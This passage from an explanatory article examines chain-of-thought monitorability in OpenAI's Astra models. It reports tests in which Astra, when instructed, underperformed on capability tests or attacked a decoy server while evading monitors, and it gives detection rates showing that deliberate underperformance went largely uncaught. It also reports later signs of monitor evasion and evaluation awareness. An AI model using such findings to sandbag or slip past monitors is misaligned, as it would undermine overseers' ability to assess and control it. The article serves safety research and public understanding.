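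The March results also showed two encouraging trends, which were that models had less control over longer traces and that reinforcement learning reduced their control. The controllability score of one small OLMo model fell by more than a factor of ten as it was trained on mathematics. Developers were relying more and more on long traces and reinforcement learning, so one might have expected controllability to stay low. But OpenAI cautioned that it didn't know why the scores were low or whether they would stay that way.

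In September, OpenAI reported that Astra controlled 60.9 per cent of its traces, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. These figures are for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens on question-answering tasks. OpenAI held length roughly constant because long traces are harder to control and Astra tends to write short ones. The UK institute's test gave 93 per cent for Astra and 48 per cent for Sol. The two tests give different levels and different ratios between the models, but both show a large increase from Sol to Astra.

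The 60.9 per cent figure is not directly comparable with the 15.4 per cent from March, which was not limited to traces of that length. The comparison with Sol is much safer. The 60.9 per cent measures how often Astra obeyed a researcher's instruction, so it shows what the model can do when asked, not how much of its reasoning it disguises unprompted.

Astra's controllability also rose during reinforcement learning, whereas the small OLMo model's had fallen. The reassuring trend in that 7-billion-parameter model, which was trained on mathematics, was a poor guide to OpenAI's largest models.

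### What monitors could tell from shorter traces

OpenAI also tested monitorability itself, mostly with the methods it had introduced in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) alongside Guan and colleagues' paper. A monitor answers a question about what a model did, and its score combines two rates:

score = share of real cases caught × share of innocent cases cleared

A monitor that catches 80 per cent of the cheating and clears 90 per cent of the honest attempts scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every attempt scores zero because it clears none of the honest ones.

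Monitors that read only the trace scored lower with Astra than with Sol at most trace lengths. OpenAI calls the overall decrease substantial and attributes most of it to Astra writing less. Astra's traces often left out the evidence the monitor needed, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. In several tests, the gap mostly disappeared when OpenAI compared longer traces of similar length. Astra's traces were less complete, but there was little sign that what they contained was less faithful.

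Two tests did show such a sign. In one, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers to health questions, but the reasons in its trace appeared to be independent of that opinion. This resembles Young's example of a model that mentions the professor's answer and then writes "I also arrive at B". Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. Young had found the opposite in earlier models, which mentioned hints in their traces but left them out of their answers. A monitor that read only Astra's traces would therefore miss acknowledgments that users could see in its answers.

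Monitors that saw only Astra's actions and outputs did better than they had with Sol. But monitors that saw both the actions and the trace, as OpenAI's do in practice, generally did worse. The UK institute's comparison, described earlier, also showed that more text doesn't guarantee better monitoring.

OpenAI says it was still comfortable releasing Astra because the model behaved better than Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But the number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor notices. If the monitor caught 80 per cent of Sol's violations and 40 per cent of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if the two models behaved identically. Nothing suggests that the monitor's performance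 fell that far, but the count alone doesn't show whether Astra behaved better or the monitor missed more of its violations. In a later revision of the system card, OpenAI added that readers should consider the alignment results together with the limits of its monitoring.

### Tests in which Astra tried to avoid detection

OpenAI also instructed Astra to misbehave, and in some cases to avoid detection. It removed the instructions from what the monitors saw.

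| Task given to Astra | Caught by a monitor reading only the trace | Caught by a monitor that also saw the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Do badly on a knowledge test and avoid detection | Under 11% | Close to 0% |
| Do badly on a programming test and avoid detection | 0% | 2.1% |
| Attack a decoy server | 100%, but much less once Astra knew of the monitor | 100% |
| Solve hard mathematics problems in secret during other work | Not reported separately | 100% |

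The monitor reading only the trace caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate failures on the knowledge test. The other monitor missed almost all of both models' deliberate failures, but it was a general-purpose system that wasn't looking specifically for them. The monitors in the last two rows had more specific targets, so the table doesn't give a consistent detection rate for OpenAI's safeguards.

Much of the difference between the rows comes from how much the actions alone reveal. An attack on a server is visible in the commands that carry it out. A wrong answer looks the same whether the model made a mistake or failed on purpose, so a monitor needs evidence of the reason, and the obvious place to look is the trace. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra deliberately underperforming in secret. Developers use capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs,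 so this is a serious weakness even if Astra never underperforms this way unprompted.

The decoy server result is also worrying because mentioning the monitor to Astra was enough to make the monitor miss attacks it would otherwise have caught. In that condition, OpenAI told Astra to carry out the attack and mentioned that a monitor would read its trace, but didn't tell it to avoid the monitor. On the knowledge test, mentioning the monitor made little difference until OpenAI also told Astra to avoid it.

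The mathematics test is the best evidence that monitoring still works when a model has to write out its reasoning. OpenAI chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, so it couldn't solve them in its activations alone. Astra solved some of them while working on another task, but the monitor detected this every time. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside text about something else, and infers that the risk is largely limited to misbehaviour that requires no chain of thought.

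That inference is too broad. A harmful task may require a lot of ordinary reasoning, about software or schedules for example, while its one incriminating step requires none. The trace could be long and necessary for the task, yet look innocent. Bürger and colleagues' medical cases followed the same pattern, with traces that left out the influence of the patient's sex. The monitor in the mathematics test was also looking specifically for irrelevant mathematics, but a monitor in real use may not have a specific kind of misbehaviour to look for.

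### What the headlines said about Astra

Much of the coverage matched the evidence better than the claim in March that AI was "hiding what it is actually thinking". Gizmodo's headline said that Astra makes it "much harder" for people to monitor how AI thinks. OpenAI had reported a substantial decrease in monitorability, so the headline was fair for monitors that read only the chain of thought, but less so for the best monitors with access to Astra's actions. Constantin's headline, that Astra "appears to think without showing its work", fits the mathematics test but not Astra's usual behaviour, since the model still writes a chain of thought for most difficult problems.

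Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gave the 60.9 per cent figure with the trace lengths it applied to, which many readers would need to interpret it. But the article said OpenAI had tested Astra on more than 13,000 tasks, which is the size of the whole test collection. OpenAI reported results only for the question-answering part.

Infobae made a more serious mistake. It credited Pachocki with Greenblatt's remark about the worst development for AI safety, then reported that Pachocki had called the story confused. A reader would have thought OpenAI's chief scientist had condemned his company's model and then defended it. Infobae also described a chain of thought as the model's steps translated into something close to English, which wrongly suggests that the trace is a version of a fuller record, made for people to read. The model generates the text itself and uses it as input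 for what follows.

The phrase "private thoughts" would add two further assumptions. It implies that the model is keeping something from its readers, but the tests in which Astra wasn't told to hide anything mostly found that it wrote less. It also implies that nobody else has access, but the J-space experiments showed that researchers can already read some of what a model computes from its activations. Every model described so far has computed some things without writing them down, including the small one that learned to multiply without any steps. Astra differs from earlier models in how much it can do this way.

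### OpenAI's study of the causes

OpenAI initially ruled out two explanations for Astra's greater controllability. It was fairly confident that it had not graded the chain of thought directly to any significant extent during training, and quite confident that architectural changes were not responsible. It observed that controllability had risen together with the ability to work without a chain of thought. Tomek Korbak, the lead author of the 2025 position paper, was by then a researcher at OpenAI. According to Gizmodo, he went further and attributed the overall decline in monitorability to greater intelligence rather than to architecture.

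On 10 November 2026, OpenAI published a more systematic study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, by Wang, Low and colleagues, with Pachocki among the senior authors. They measured how different parts of a model's development affected two properties, controllability and the ability to reason without a chain of thought. These correspond roughly to the reasons for optimism in the 2025 paper. A model that can do more without writing out its reasoning has less need to write it, and one with more control over its trace can more easily depart from its usual habits.

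Wang and colleagues found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model, the version before any reinforcement learning, has lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next at position i, then over N tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ ln pᵢ)

Perplexity falls from 8 to 4 when the probability a model gives each correct token rises from 1/8 to 1/4. Developers try to lower perplexity in nearly all base models, so this finding means that ordinary progress reduces how much reasoning a model needs to write down. A company could avoid recurrent depth and still end up with a model that writes down less of its reasoning.

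Some architectural changes also improved reasoning without written steps, while reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models could increase controllability. This is consistent with what OpenAI had said in September about architecture and controllability. It fits less well with Korbak's broader statement, because an architecture that improves unwritten reasoning could lower monitorability without affecting controllability. Judging by Pachocki's figure for Astra's depth, the effect in that model may still have been small.

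Wang and colleagues call both properties imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may write it out anyway, and a model that can follow instructions about its trace may never alter it unprompted. According to Инк, a Russian business magazine, models with more control over their traces were not always better at avoiding monitors in OpenAI's tests. Astra improved at both, but results from one model can't show that greater control causes better avoidance.

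Even so, the researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. The proxies support this as a forecast of what models will be able to do, but they are weaker evidence of how models will behave, which also depends on what training rewards. Developers also have some choice in how easy their models are to monitor. Earlier OpenAI research, which Инк describes, found that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger one with a short chain. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power to do so, so a company would have to accept higher costs and slower answers.

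OpenAI has said it is also looking at ways to monitor activations, and at training that encourages informative traces without teaching models to hide things. It promised in the Astra system card not to accept further losses in monitoring "beyond a limit", but Gizmodo pointed out that the company did not define the limit.

That omission became more important with a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to OpenAI's summary of its safety tests, quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests and showed more signs of recognising evaluations. Mowshowitz expects such monitoring to have little value soon in the cases where it matters most, though he acknowledges that monitors with access to both the trace and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. Without a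 published limit, outsiders can't tell whether the new model came close to it.
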